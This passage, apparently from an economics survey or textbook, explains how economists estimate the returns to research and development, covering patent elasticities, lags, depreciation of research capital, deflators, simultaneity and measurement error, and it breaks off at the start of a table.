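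Economists can sometimes set limits on a true elasticity by running the regression in both directions. Predicting patents from research spending gives too low a figure if spending contains random error, while predicting spending from patents and inverting the result gives too high a figure because patents also vary randomly. For the larger firms in the 1976 cross-section, Griliches reported limits of 0.8 and about 1.3, so an elasticity of 1 is quite possible. For changes within firms, the reverse regression gave a coefficient of 0.1 to 0.2, which implies an upper limit between 5 and 10. He did not take those values seriously as estimates, since they mostly reflect the randomness of patents. The range is too wide to show whether a firm that expands its research gets diminishing returns. The narrower cross-section range does not show this either, because the method corrects only for random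 error and not for the effect of better scientists.

In Griliches's 1984 account, Pakes found in his work on share prices that research spending was almost free of random error, while patents contained a good deal of it, especially in changes over time within a firm. Random error in patents makes the estimated elasticity less precise but does not shrink it, so this finding seems to count against attenuation. But Pakes tested whether spending moved with patents and with the firm's market value. Developing an existing product can raise market value without leading to new patents, so spending that looks free of error in his test may still be a poor measure of inventive research.

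The same study points to a bias in the opposite direction. Events that made a firm's research more valuable raised its research spending for years afterwards, and its patents rose at almost the same time. If firms respond to better prospects by both doing more research and patenting more readily, a problem called simultaneity, even 0.3 to 0.6 could be too high.

In 1990 Griliches judged the evidence for diminishing returns within firms "suggestive but not conclusive". The explanations can all be partly true, and we can't tell from the panels how much of the gap each one accounts for. An elasticity near 1 reasonably describes how patenting varied with research spending across large firms. Using it to predict what one firm would gain from a bigger budget also requires assuming that firms with bigger budgets had no other advantage.

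### Why the delay stayed hidden

The panel studies were also meant to show how long research takes to produce a patent, so Pakes and Griliches estimated a separate coefficient for each year's spending.

| Research spending in | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The current year | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| One year earlier | −0.10 | 0.09 |
| Two years earlier | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Three years earlier | −0.04 | 0.09 |
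| Four years earlier | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| Five years earlier | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Taken literally, these figures mean that research leads to patents either at once or after five years, with no effect in between. The same pattern had appeared in the working paper, *Patents and R and D at the Firm Level* (1980), and Pakes and Griliches found it disturbing.

A firm's research spending changes little from one year to the next, which makes it hard to tell how long research takes to produce patents. The following table shows the spending of two imaginary firms, in millions of dollars, and the patents each would produce if research worked immediately and if it took two years. The elasticity is 1 in every case.

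| Year | Steady firm: spending | Patents, no delay | Patents, two-year delay | Uneven firm: spending | Patents, no delay | Patents, two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | | | 100 | | |
| 2 | 110 | | | 100 | | |
| 3 | 121 | 121 | 121 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| 4 | 133 | 133 | 133 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 146 | 146 | 146 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 6 | 161 | 161 | 161 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

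The steady firm's spending grows by 10 per cent a year. It would therefore get the same number of patents each year from one patent per million dollars with no delay as from 1.21 patents per million dollars with a two-year delay. The firm's constant absorbs the difference between 1 and 1.21, so no statistical method could recover the delay from this firm's data, however many years they covered. The delay can be seen in the uneven firm's data, because its single large budget produces a jump in patents in year 3 if there is no delay and in year 5 if the delay is two years.

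Real companies fall between these cases, most of them closer to the steady firm. Only the small irregularities in their budgets help identify the lag between spending and patents, and chance variation in patents easily hides the effects of those irregularities. One year's coefficient can then be raised and the next one's lowered with hardly any change in the regression's predictions, which is how negative coefficients arise. The sum of the coefficients is much more reliable because it depends on how patents respond to lasting changes in spending, not on how that response is divided among years.

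The coefficient on the fifth year back may also reflect the effect of all the older research that the equation leaves out, because a company's spending six or seven years ago is nearly the same as its spending five years ago. Longer records would have helped, but few existed. Pakes and Griliches planned to add the many companies that had started reporting their research in 1972, although this would leave them with fewer past years of spending for each company.

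The large coefficient on the current year may also be partly misleading. A promising laboratory result can lead a firm to apply for a patent and increase its development budget in the same year, which makes spending look like an immediate cause of the patent. But Pakes and Griliches thought the coefficient could be genuine, because the average time from start to completion in records of individual research projects was a little over a year. Their own estimates implied an average delay of 1.6 years with the negative coefficients ignored.

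Hall, Griliches and Hausman revisited the question in 1986 and found little evidence of a lag between research spending and patents, which mostly moved together in the same year. Since firms often apply for patents early in a project, the timing of patents is a poor guide to how long research takes to improve products or profits. Uncertainty about that delay also affects estimates of private returns. Pakes and Griliches noted that two earlier studies had obtained very different returns from the same research data because they assumed different delays.

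### Later count models

Fixed-effects count models usually assume that a firm's patents in one year do not affect its later research spending. This is unlikely, since a company that makes a lucky discovery will often expand the laboratory that made it. Economists have therefore developed dynamic count models, in which a firm's current patents can depend on its earlier patents as well as on its research. Some versions also allow past success to affect later spending, or include a stock of unpatented knowledge that affects patenting across many firms. Others, called hurdle models, use one equation for whether a firm patents at all and a second for how many patents it obtains.

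*Patents, R&D and Lag Effects* re-examined the lag between research spending and patents, using data on American manufacturers from 1982 to 1992. It applied both dynamic models and models with separate coefficients for past years of spending, and it introduced a more flexible way of describing the differences between firms. Flexibility matters because a model that assumes the wrong distribution for those differences may attribute some of their effect to research.

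This later work does not appear to have closed the gap. Estimated elasticities still vary greatly with the specification, and patents respond much less to changes in a firm's own research spending than economists had expected. The newer models deal better with zeros, random variation and the effects of past success, but their estimates still depend mainly on small changes in research budgets that firms chose themselves. Tax thresholds and grant competitions offer a more direct test because they can serve as instruments.

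## Building a stock of research capital

Most studies of research and productivity assume that research capital loses 15 per cent of its value each year. Economists have never had much direct evidence for that figure. The choice of rate hardly affects the elasticities they estimate, which helps explain why the figure has lasted, but it strongly affects the rates of return they calculate from them.

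They need the rate to turn a firm's yearly spending into a stock. The perpetual inventory method does this by adding each year's spending to what remains of last year's stock:

$$K_t=(1-\delta)K_{t-1}+R_t$$

Here δ is the depreciation rate and R is research spending, adjusted for inflation. The formula needs a starting value, because a firm's records usually begin long after its research did. Economists generally assume that spending had been growing at a steady rate, g. The stock then grows at the same rate, so each year's spending has to replace the share δ that depreciates and add a further share g. The stock at the start of the first recorded year is therefore

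$$K_0=\frac{R_1}{g+\delta}$$

Any error in this starting value shrinks as the old stock depreciates. At 15 per cent a year, about a fifth of the error remains after ten years.

### Why the rate matters for returns but not for elasticities

Suppose a firm spends 100 on research in its first recorded year and its spending grows by 5 per cent a year. Its output is 2,000 and its research capital elasticity is 0.1. The gross return is γY/K, as before, and the net return is the gross return minus depreciation.

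| | 15% depreciation | 30% depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 500 | 286 |
| Gross return | 40% | 70% |
| Net return | 25% | 40% |

Research looks more profitable here when its results go out of date faster because the elasticity and output together fix the contribution of research capital at 200 a year, and a higher depreciation rate means dividing that 200 by a smaller stock. But the net return does not always rise with the depreciation rate. With an elasticity of 0.05, the contribution would be 100, equal to the year's spending, and the net return would be 5 per cent at either depreciation rate. With an elasticity of 0.03, the net return would be −3 per cent at the lower rate and −9 per cent at the higher one.

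The elasticity itself barely changes because it depends on proportional differences in research capital. A second firm with twice the spending and the same growth rate would have a stock of 1,000 or 571, which is twice the first firm's stock in either case. Both stocks also grow by 5 per cent a year whichever rate the economist chooses. Hall (2007), in *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, gives the general result in logarithms:

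$$\log K_{it}\approx\log R_{it}-\log(g_i+\delta_i)$$

If a firm's growth and depreciation rates are steady, the last term is a constant, and the firm's own constant in the regression absorbs it. The choice of depreciation rate matters more when spending changes abruptly. If the first firm spent 200 instead of 100, a jump that few firms make, its stock would grow that year by 25 per cent with 15 per cent depreciation and by 40 per cent with 30 per cent.

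### Where the 15 per cent came from

According to Hall, researchers took the figure from Griliches, who had chosen it for his own work. His 1979 paper shows how little evidence there was at the time. Griliches thought that a firm's research capital probably depreciated at "a rather high rate", and cited what he called scattered evidence from Ariel Pakes and Mark Schankerman. Because much commercial research was short-term, he expected its effect to peak after three to five years and little of the benefit to remain private after ten. His description is arguably closer to a rate of 30 per cent, which leaves 3 per cent of the original value after ten years, than to a rate of 15 per cent, which leaves 20 per cent.

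The figure lasted partly because researchers who tried other rates got much the same elasticities and had no easy way to estimate a better one. In principle, they could use the data to estimate how the effect of a year's research fades, but firms' research budgets change too little from year to year, which also makes it hard to estimate the delay between research and patents. In Hall's data on American manufacturers, the logarithm of research spending had a correlation of 0.99 with its value a year earlier.

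The convention is still in use. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (Shermatov, Robin and Geuna, 2026) builds patent stocks with the same method and a depreciation rate of 15 per cent. Using 10 per cent instead did not significantly affect the results.

### How rivals make knowledge obsolete

A firm's research capital loses value mainly because competitors copy its methods or bring out better products, not because it wears out through use as a machine does. The firm then earns less from its knowledge even if it has lost none of it. The depreciation rate therefore depends on competition, patent protection and the pace of research elsewhere, all of which vary between industries and over time.

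When research capital depreciates, the firm can lose much more than society does. Griliches considered a new product that is 10 per cent better than an existing one and costs half as much to develop as the original did. A rival may find the project worthwhile because the new product can capture most of the first inventor's profits. The first inventor's research capital then loses most of its value, although society keeps the old knowledge and gains a modest improvement. Griliches therefore expected social depreciation to be slower than private depreciation, and slower still for public research, but he could not say by how much. A depreciation rate suited to calculating private returns may be far too high for calculating social returns.

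Even firms in the same industry may need different depreciation rates. *Depreciation of Business R&D Capital* (Li and Hall, 2016) reports Li's earlier finding that market leaders had lower depreciation rates than their followers in every American high-technology industry she studied. Using a single rate for all firms would understate the leaders' research capital relative to that of their followers.

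### Attempts to estimate the rate

In many countries, owners must pay regular fees to keep a patent in force. Pakes and Schankerman used the age at which owners stop paying to estimate how quickly patents lose their value. Li and Hall point out that renewals provide no information about unpatented research and little about the most valuable patents, whose owners would pay the low fees in any case. An invention can also stay profitable after its patent expires.

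Hall estimated depreciation for all research spending, patented or not. She assumed that research earned a normal return and calculated the depreciation rate this implied, whereas the usual method assumes a depreciation rate and calculates the return. She did this in two ways for American manufacturers from 1974 to 2003, using 16,750 annual observations.

The first way used the production function. A firm that minimises its costs should hold research capital, K, and physical capital, A, in amounts that satisfy

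$$\frac{\gamma}{\beta}=\frac{c_K K}{c_A A}$$

Here γ and β are the elasticities of output with respect to the two kinds of capital, and c is the annual cost of holding a dollar of each, mainly the required return plus depreciation. Hall estimated the elasticities and set the required return at the Treasury bill rate plus 5 percentage points. With physical capital depreciating at 10 per cent, she could solve for the depreciation of research capital.

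The estimated depreciation rate was −6 per cent, which would mean that old research became more valuable every year. The estimate was negative in all six five-year periods studied, but it is hard to take literally. Research spending at the median firm grew by 6 per cent a year, so the formula for the starting stock, which divides by the sum of the growth and depreciation rates, would require dividing by zero.

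The estimate is so poor partly because depreciation has two opposing effects in this calculation. A higher rate raises the annual cost of each dollar of research capital but reduces the number of dollars in the stock. If spending grows at about the required rate of return, the effects nearly cancel and the data contain almost no information about depreciation. The firm with an elasticity of 0.05 illustrates this, since its net return equalled its growth rate whatever the depreciation rate. Hall also suggested that firms in the 1970s and early 1980s may have invested in research because they expected it to become more productive. That optimism would wrongly appear in the calculation as a low cost of research capital.

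Her second method used stock-market values. She found that a dollar of research capital, calculated with the usual 15 per cent depreciation rate, added about half as much to a firm's market value as a dollar of physical assets. If investors value both kinds of capital equally, the measured stock must be too large and the true depreciation rate higher than 15 per cent. Her preferred estimate was 27.5 per cent for the whole period, ranging from 18 per cent in 1999–2003 to 34.5 per cent in 1984–93.

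The two methods also disagree within industries.

| Industry group | Rate from production function | Rate from market value |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs and medical instruments | −10.9% | 14.9% |
| Chemicals | −2.3% | 19.4% |
| Miscellaneous | −2.3% | 20.7% |
| Computers and scientific instruments | −5.0% | 30.6% |
| Metals and machinery | −1.8% | 31.5% |
| Electrical equipment | −3.0% | 35.7% |

The market-value estimates fit what is known about competition in some of these industries. Drug companies have strong patents and long-lived products. In computers and instruments, the estimate reached almost 50 per cent in 1984–88, when personal computers were displacing older machines. But the estimates for single periods can be erratic. For the miscellaneous group, they fall from 90 per cent in 1984–88 to 4 per cent in 1999–2003.

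The overall figure is also sensitive to method. Two simpler statistical procedures gave about 41 per cent instead of 27.5. An earlier draft, *R&D, Productivity, and Market Value* (Hall, 2006), gave a range across periods of 20 to 50 per cent, while the later version gave 20 to 40 per cent. The market-value rates may be too high in general. Investors could discount research capital because it is risky, and errors in measuring it would lower its estimated value further. The calculation would count both effects as depreciation.

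Both methods also ignore the cost of expanding a laboratory quickly. If firms cannot hire and organise researchers fast enough, research capital may earn more or less than a normal return for years, which distorts the estimated depreciation rate. Hall concluded that private depreciation is probably variable and higher than 15 per cent, and warned against treating the return to research as fixed.

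Li and Hall developed a method that needs only an industry's sales and research spending. They assumed that research raises an industry's profit rate, with diminishing returns:

$$I(R)=I_\Omega\left(1-e^{-R/\theta}\right)$$

I is the profit rate due to research, I_Ω is the highest rate that research could achieve, and θ determines how much spending it takes to approach that maximum. Profits start after two years and then shrink by the depreciation rate each year. Firms spend until another dollar of research would add only a dollar to the present value of future profits. The faster profits shrink, the less firms spend, so Li and Hall could estimate the depreciation rate that best explained actual spending in ten American industries from 1987 to 2007.

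Most of the depreciation rates were above 15 per cent. Drugs had the lowest rate, and four kinds of information-technology hardware averaged 28 per cent. Roughly comparable Japanese industries averaged 34 per cent in 2002–2012. The rate for the American car industry was 73.3 per cent.

These estimates depend on the assumed return, which Li and Hall initially set at 8.9 per cent, the average return on corporate assets. Because American car makers had been losing money and aerospace companies had thin margins, Li and Hall repeated the calculation for both industries with a return of 1 per cent. The depreciation rates fell to between 7 and 15 per cent. The data on spending and sales could not show whether car makers' research was becoming obsolete very quickly or had earned little. The estimates can also lead to circular reasoning, because an economist who uses one of these depreciation rates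 to calculate the return to research will partly recover the return that Li and Hall assumed.

Asking firms directly has not settled how fast research capital depreciates. In two British surveys in 2011 and 2012, the median answer was that research stayed useful for six years. But when the same person answered twice for the same company, the two answers differed by 3.9 years on average. Britain's statistics office eventually adopted a depreciation rate of 16 per cent for all industries.

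### Adjusting research spending for inflation

Research capital should measure how much research a firm has done, so economists divide each year's spending by a price index, known as a deflator, before adding it to the stock. Because nobody sells a standard unit of research, the index has to follow the prices of what laboratories buy, mainly researchers' time, equipment and materials.

In the 1970s the US National Science Foundation used a price index for the whole economy to adjust research spending for inflation. Griliches objected that this gave too little weight to highly skilled labour. Another index, from the research organisation Battelle, measured the total cost of research per scientist. It would rise if each scientist got more equipment, so an increase in research could appear as an increase in prices. Griliches preferred a proposal by S. Jaffe to average an index of labour pay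 with a price index for the output of non-financial companies, and Hall used a version of this in her study.

The choice can make a large difference over time. Suppose a research budget grows by 8 per cent a year while general prices rise by 3 per cent, researchers' pay rises by 5 per cent and equipment prices fall by 10 per cent.

| Deflator | Growth in real research per year | Real research after 20 years (start = 1) |
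|---|---|---|
| General prices | 4.9% | 2.6 |
| Researchers' pay | 2.9% | 1.8 |
| Half pay, half general prices | 3.8% | 2.1 |
| 45% pay, 45% general prices, 10% equipment | 5.3% | 2.8 |

A pay index correctly adjusts research spending for inflation if salaries rise because companies are competing for the same scientists. If salaries rise because scientists are better trained, the index wrongly treats an improvement in research as inflation. Equipment spending is also hard to adjust. When Griliches was writing, the American national accounts assumed that computer prices never changed, while independent studies found that they were falling by 20 to 30 per cent a year after allowing for quality. Laboratories were getting far more computing for their money than official figures implied. The same problem arises in adjusting the research spending of AI laboratories.

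In a panel of firms, the choice of deflator has little effect on the elasticity as long as every firm has the same one, because the year constants absorb the difference. The choice matters much more in a study of a whole economy over time. A deflator that rises more slowly makes research appear to have grown faster, so each unit of research appears to have achieved less for the same output. A deflator based on pay and equipment prices also can't show whether discoveries have become easier or harder to make. Griliches noted that a breakthrough may lower the real cost of research in a field without changing any salary.

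Output prices can affect the results just as much. Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen (2009) describe a comparison across American industries for 1973–89 in which Griliches estimated a return to research of 35.7 per cent. Official output prices allowed for quality improvements only in the computer industry, and without that industry the estimate fell to 13.4 per cent. When he corrected the figures for semiconductors and drugs, the estimate without computers rose to 34.8 per cent.

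### Research in the national accounts

In 2013 the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the American national accounts, began to count research and development as investment. It had previously treated business research as a current expense, like electricity. The firm in the earlier example spends 100 on its own research. That research used to add nothing to measured output until it led to something the firm could sell. It now counts as an investment good that the firm produces for itself, so gross domestic product is 100 higher.

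The depreciation rate affects net domestic product but not gross domestic product, which does not subtract depreciation. At a rate of 15 per cent, the firm's opening stock of 500 loses 75 during the year, and its research adds 25 to net product. At 30 per cent, the opening stock is 286 and loses 86, so research adds only 14.

The Bureau had already tried several depreciation rates. Its 2006 experimental research accounts used 15 per cent as the main assumption for all research, and the 2007 accounts used separate rates for different industries, based on the midpoints of published estimates. According to Li and Hall, the Bureau adds research to the stock without delay and includes failed projects, on the grounds that these also produce useful knowledge. The statistical agency Eurostat recommends that European countries without better information assume a service life of ten years, which corresponds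 to a depreciation rate of about 20 per cent.

Counting research as investment corrects an omission, but it makes knowledge production functions harder to estimate. Research spending now adds to measured output in the year it takes place, whether or not it leads to anything useful. The revised output figures will therefore have some correlation with research capital even if the research achieved nothing. One remedy is to subtract research investment from output before estimating the equation.

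## Research capital and productivity in American and French firms

Manufacturers with more research capital tend to produce more than others with the same labour and plant. The evidence that a firm's output rises when it adds to its research capital is much weaker. The patent studies found a similar gap between cross-section and within-firm estimates. The gap is harder to interpret in studies of output, because a firm's sales depend far more on its workforce, factories and market conditions than on its research.

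### American manufacturers, 1966–77

Griliches and Mairesse (1998), in *Productivity and R&D at the Firm Level*, a study that first appeared in 1984, followed 133 large American companies for twelve years. The companies had reported their research spending regularly since 1963 and had more than 10,000 employees on average. Griliches and Mairesse measured output by sales, divided by a price index for the firm's industry, and built research capital with the usual 15 per cent depreciation rate. They estimated the 1979 equation in terms of output per worker:

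$$\log\frac{Y}{L}=\text{constant}+gt+a\log\frac{C}{L}+\gamma\log\frac{K}{L}+(s-1)\log L+u$$

Here s is the sum of the elasticities of labour, physical capital and research capital. If s is 1, doubling all three inputs doubles output (constant returns to scale), and the log L term disappears. Griliches and Mairesse estimated the equation both with s fixed at 1 and with s free. The table gives their research capital elasticities. "Scientific" firms are those in chemicals, drugs, computers, electronics and instruments. The cross-section columns pool all the annual observations, but about 90 per cent of the variation in them is between firms.

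| Firms | Cross-section, s = 1 | Cross-section, s free | Within firms, s = 1 | Within firms, s free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 133 | 0.073 | 0.054 | 0.150 | 0.080 |
| 77 scientific firms | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.111 | 0.021 |
| 56 other firms | −0.007 | 0.010 | 0.124 | −0.015 |

In the cross-section, research capital is strongly related to output among scientific firms but not among the others. These estimates hardly change when returns to scale, s, are fixed, but the within-firm estimates depend largely on whether they are. With s free, the within-firm elasticity of output with respect to research capital is indistinguishable from zero for scientific firms. The same regression implies that a scientific firm that doubled its labour, plant and research capital would raise its output by only 74 per cent. Griliches and Mairesse found such sharply decreasing returns unreasonable and took them as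 a sign that something was wrong with the model.

The difficulty arose partly because plant, research capital and time rose steadily together within each firm, so raising one coefficient and lowering another would worsen the fit only slightly. In the computer industry, the within-firm elasticity of research capital was 0.50 and that of plant was −0.06. In instruments, the elasticity of research capital was −0.32 and that of plant was 0.49.

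The same problem undermined a test of whether research had become less effective in the 1970s. With the elasticity of plant fixed at 0.25, the research elasticity of scientific firms fell from 0.17 in 1966–71 to about zero in 1972–77, but the time trend rose from 0.3 to 3.4 per cent a year, an acceleration that contradicted everything else known about the period. When Griliches and Mairesse also fixed the trend at 2.5 per cent, the research elasticity was about 0.08 in both periods. They did not regard this as strong evidence for 0.08, because the estimate depended on the two values they had assumed.

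### French manufacturers

Cunéo and Mairesse (1984), in *Productivity and R&D at the Firm Level in French Manufacturing*, studied 182 firms over 1972–77 using French data that allowed better measurement. They could measure output by value added (sales less purchased materials) and separate research staff and equipment from the rest of the firm. The cross-section elasticity was 0.20. Within firms the relationship was less robust, as in America, but still significant and of a plausible size. They attributed this largely to the better data.

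Hall and Mairesse (1995) repeated these studies on French firms of the 1980s in *Exploring the Relationship Between R&D and Productivity in French Manufacturing Firms*. They used one dataset to compare the methods then in use, including different measures of research capital and equations in levels and in growth rates. They also compared estimating the elasticity directly with estimating the rate of return, which relates output growth to the ratio of research spending to output. Hall and Mairesse preferred the elasticity. It was positive in every version and fairly robust, but the strength of the result depended on whether the equation allowed for permanent characteristics of firms and industries, which were correlated with research capital. A longer record of past research spending also helped predict a firm's productivity growth.

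One of those permanent characteristics is the education of the workforce. Mairesse and Sassenou (1991), in *R&D and Productivity*, report a cross-section elasticity of 0.16 for 296 French firms in scientific industries, which fell to 0.10 once the equation included employees' skills and a constant for each industry. Firms that do a lot of research also employ many highly qualified people outside the laboratory, so a cross-section regression that measures labor only by headcount includes their contribution in the estimated effect of research. Adding skills makes no such difference to estimates based on changes within firms, because a firm's mix of skills changes slowly.

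### The spread of published estimates

Mairesse and Sassenou compared firm-level studies from the United States, France and Japan and found that average cross-section elasticities ranged from 0.05 to 0.20, with higher values in scientific industries. Industry differences account for much of the spread. For example, adding industry constants lowered the elasticity from 0.16 to 0.07 among 112 Japanese firms in scientific industries.

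The later survey by Hall and colleagues covered many more studies and concluded that private returns to research are strongly positive and somewhat higher than those on ordinary capital. But the returns vary enormously. One American study they cite found 25 per cent for large firms in chemicals and 160 per cent in transport equipment. A few unusual firms can also dominate an estimate. In another study, replacing least squares with a method less sensitive to extreme observations reduced the estimated return by 29.5 per cent.

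Surveys of this kind depend on what researchers publish and on which figures the reviewer picks. Mairesse and Sassenou suspected that many studies with negative or inconclusive results had never been published. In *R&D and productivity in OECD firms and industries*, Ugur, Trushin and colleagues tried to address both problems with a meta-analysis, which treats published estimates as data. Earlier reviewers had usually taken one figure or a range from each study. Ugur and colleagues collected every estimate they could find, 1,253 from 65 studies, of which 773 were elasticities for firms.

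Ugur and colleagues (2015) explained their test for publication bias in an earlier draft. It relates each published estimate, e, to its standard error, SE:

$$e_i=\beta_0+\beta_1 SE_i+u_i$$

Suppose the true elasticity is 0.05. A large study with a standard error of 0.02 will often find a statistically significant effect, because an estimate above 0.04 is enough. In a small study with a standard error of 0.08, the estimate must exceed 0.16. If journals reject insignificant results, or researchers keep changing the specification until they get a significant one, the small studies that are published will report elasticities at least three times too large. Published estimates will then rise with their standard errors, which makes β₁ positive. The intercept, β₀, is the estimate expected from a study with no sampling error, so it roughly corrects for the bias. β₁ can also be positive without this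 selection. Studies confined to scientific industries, for instance, tend to have both fewer firms and higher elasticities.

The average elasticity and average return were positive but smaller than most earlier reviews had found. Ugur and colleagues attributed the difference to what they called double selection, in which researchers searched for significant results and reviewers then chose "representative" or "preferred" estimates from among them. Even after the meta-analysis allowed for differences in data and method, the firm-level estimates varied too much for any average to serve as a general rule.

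Firms' average gross return on research was 14 per cent, less than the 15 per cent annual depreciation of research capital that the same studies usually assume. Taken literally, this means the average firm lost money on its research. Ugur and colleagues thought it more likely that the estimates were too low. One reason is that most of the estimates compare research spending with output growth in the same year, but products often take longer than that to develop. In one survey that Hall and colleagues cite, 45 per cent of companies said it typically took one to two years from the start of development to introduce a product, and another 40 per cent said two to five.

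The estimates also treat all research spending as an addition to research capital, although much of it only replaces what has gone out of date. The firm in the previous section that spent 100 and lost 75 to depreciation added only 25 to its stock. An equation that relates its growth to the full 100 yields a quarter of the true return, so an estimate of 14 per cent would imply a true return of 56 per cent. That correction is probably too large, because when Hall and Mairesse used spending net of depreciation for their French firms, the return rose by only about 5 to 7 per cent.

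### Simultaneity

A firm adjusts both its research budget and its workforce to its prospects. Adjusting the research budget biases the estimated elasticity of output with respect to research capital upward, while adjusting the workforce biases it downward. The upward bias is also a risk in the patent studies. Several studies have found higher elasticities when research capital is measured at the end of the year rather than the beginning, as one would expect if a year's sales affected that year's research.

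The response of employment has the opposite effect. In a boom, a firm hires people but also asks its existing staff to work longer hours, which company accounts do not record. Output therefore rises by more than the new recruits could have produced. The regression attributes the whole increase to the recruits, so the estimated labour elasticity is too high and too little of the output growth is attributed to plant and research capital.

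Griliches and Mairesse roughly estimated the size of this second effect. Assuming a true labour elasticity of 0.6, they calculated that its estimate would be biased upward by about 0.04 between firms and 0.20 within them. Each of the other two elasticities would be biased downward by about 30 to 40 per cent of that amount, so a true research elasticity of 0.10 would appear as only 0.02 to 0.04 within firms. The bias is much smaller between firms because booms and slumps average out over the years.

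They tried to avoid the problem by removing labour from the equation. A competitive firm that maximises its profits hires until another worker adds just enough revenue to cover the wage. In the Cobb-Douglas model this makes employment proportional to output at a given wage, and substituting for labour gives

$$\log Y=\frac{a\log C+\gamma\log K+\text{other terms}}{1-b}$$

where b is the labour elasticity. For the 57 scientific firms that had not been through a merger, the ordinary within-firm estimate of γ was −0.03 with constant returns imposed. In the new equation the coefficient on research capital was 0.23, which implies a γ of 0.09 if b is 0.6. But the coefficient on plant was 0.43, when plausible elasticities would have made it about 0.75. The method also made little difference elsewhere. Hall and Mairesse found that it left the within-firm research elasticity of French firms almost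 unchanged and lowered the cross-section one.

Most later researchers have used past values of the inputs as instruments. They first take differences between years, which removes each firm's constant. The change in research capital from 1985 to 1986 may still reflect an unexpected rise in sales in 1986, but the level of research capital in 1983 cannot if nobody foresaw that rise in 1983. An economist can therefore estimate the elasticity from the part of the 1985–86 change that the 1983 figures predict. The generalised method of moments (GMM) combines many such instruments and finds the coefficients that bring their correlation with the equation's errors as close to zero as possible.

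Mairesse and Hall (1996), in *Estimating the Productivity of Research and Development*, applied GMM to data on about 1,000 manufacturers in France and 1,000 in the United States. Each sample accounted for more than half of its country's research. Simultaneity caused more bias in the American data than in the French. They suggested that American firms might depend more on current earnings to pay for research, so that their research spending rose when sales did.

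Lagged instruments are weak because a firm's past research spending does little to predict how that spending will change. Hall and colleagues note that the logarithm of research spending behaves almost like a random walk, a series in which each change is unrelated to what came before. The 1983 level therefore predicts almost nothing about the change in 1986, and estimates that rely on differences alone can be very imprecise. Adding equations in levels, with past changes as the instruments, makes the estimates more precise but requires the further assumption that past changes are unrelated to the firm's permanent advantages. The results are often close to those of an ordinary regression, which could mean that simultaneity matters little or that the further assumption is wrong.

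Proxy methods use a firm's decisions to infer what its managers knew about its productivity. Suppose that managers can see how productive their firm is this year and buy more materials when productivity is higher. Among firms with the same plant and research capital, those that buy more must then be more productive. Economists can therefore use these purchases to control for productivity when estimating the labour elasticity. The method fails if purchases also vary for other reasons, such as a cheap supplier or a shortage of credit.

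Early proxy methods assumed that productivity changed over time for reasons unrelated to research, which made them unsuitable for measuring what research contributes. Doraszelski and Jaumandreu (2013) built research into the process by which productivity evolves. In simplified form,

$$\omega_{it}=h(\omega_{i,t-1},R_{i,t-1})+\xi_{it}$$

where ω is the logarithm of productivity, R is research spending and ξ is a surprise. The function h gives the productivity a firm can expect this year from last year's productivity and research. Because the firm chose last year's budget before the surprise occurred, the budget cannot be a response to it. The model has no need of a research capital stock or an assumed depreciation rate, since h determines how long the benefits last.

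Suppose that 80 per cent of any productivity advantage lasts into the next year and that the coefficient on the logarithm of last year's research is 0.02. A firm that permanently doubles its research then gains nothing in the first year, about 1.4 per cent in the second and eventually about 7 per cent, so the long-run elasticity is 0.1. An equation that relates growth to research in the same year would miss almost all of this gain. Ugur and colleagues cite Doraszelski and Jaumandreu as evidence that same-year estimates are too low, and recommend models of this kind for future research.

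This is the most convincing treatment of simultaneity for annual company data, because it allows a firm to adjust its research in response to everything it already knows about its own productivity. It would still give too high an estimate if managers could foresee part of the productivity change it treats as unexpected, for instance because they knew a competitor was about to close.

### Measurement error

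Attenuation, one possible reason for the low within-firm estimates in the patent studies, affects research capital too. Let x* be the true logarithm of research capital and v a random error, so that the economist observes x = x* + v. The logarithm of output, y, is γx* + u. A regression of y on x estimates the covariance of the two divided by the variance of x. Since v is unrelated to both x* and u, it adds to the variance of x but not to the covariance:

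$$\hat\gamma=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x,y)}{\operatorname{Var}(x)}=\gamma\,\frac{\sigma^2_{x^*}}{\sigma^2_{x^*}+\sigma^2_v}$$

Suppose that x* has a variance of 1, of which 0.1 is within firms, and that v has a variance of 0.05, all of it within firms. The estimated elasticity is then 1/1.05, or 95 per cent, of its true value in the data as a whole, but only 0.1/0.15, or 67 per cent, within firms. A true elasticity of 0.08 would be estimated as 0.076 from the full data and 0.053 from the variation within firms.

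Controlling for other inputs makes the shrinkage worse. If changes in plant and the time trend account for half of the true within-firm variation in research capital, only 0.05 remains to estimate the elasticity. The error is still 0.05, so the estimate is only half the true value. Errors in measuring plant, by contrast, can raise the research elasticity, because research capital moves with plant and picks up some of its effect. In the American data, research elasticities tended to be substantial when those for plant were implausibly low.

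One remedy for measurement error is to compare years that are further apart. Suppose the logarithm of true research capital changes each year by an independent amount with a variance of 0.02, and each year's measurement has an independent error with a variance of 0.05. A measured one-year change then has a true variance of 0.02 and an error variance of 0.10, because it uses two measurements, so the estimated elasticity is only 17 per cent of the true one. Over ten years the true variance grows to 0.20 while the error variance stays at 0.10, and the estimate rises to 67 per cent of the true elasticity. In the French data, Hall and Mairesse found more significant research elasticities over long intervals than from one year to the next.

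Long differences reduce the bias from measurement error only if the errors are independent from year to year, and errors in a capital stock usually are not. If an economist sets the starting stock too high, every later value is too high. Griliches and Mairesse compared each firm's average for 1966–71 with its average for 1972–77, which should have removed most short-lived errors, but the coefficient on plant in their equation without labour was still much smaller than expected. A second record of the same research, such as the firm's return to a government survey, would be a better remedy, because it can serve as an instrument if its errors are unrelated to those in the company's accounts.

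### Double counting

Firms' accounts include researchers in both research spending and employment, and laboratory equipment in both research spending and physical capital. Mark Schankerman showed in 1981 how this double counting distorts the measured inputs and their shares of cost.

Two hypothetical firms each have 900 production workers. The first also has 100 researchers and five times as much research capital as the second, which has 20 researchers. If the true research elasticity is 0.1, the first firm's output is about 17 per cent higher. But the recorded workforces include researchers, so they are 1,000 and 920. An equation with a labour elasticity of 0.6 therefore attributes about 5 per cent higher output to the first firm's larger workforce, although its additional employees are all researchers. The remaining difference implies a research elasticity of 0.07 instead of 0.1.

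The remedy is to subtract researchers from the workforce and laboratory equipment from plant, and to add laboratory materials back into value added. Mairesse and Sassenou report how these corrections affect cross-section elasticities in two samples.

| Sample | Uncorrected | Corrected |
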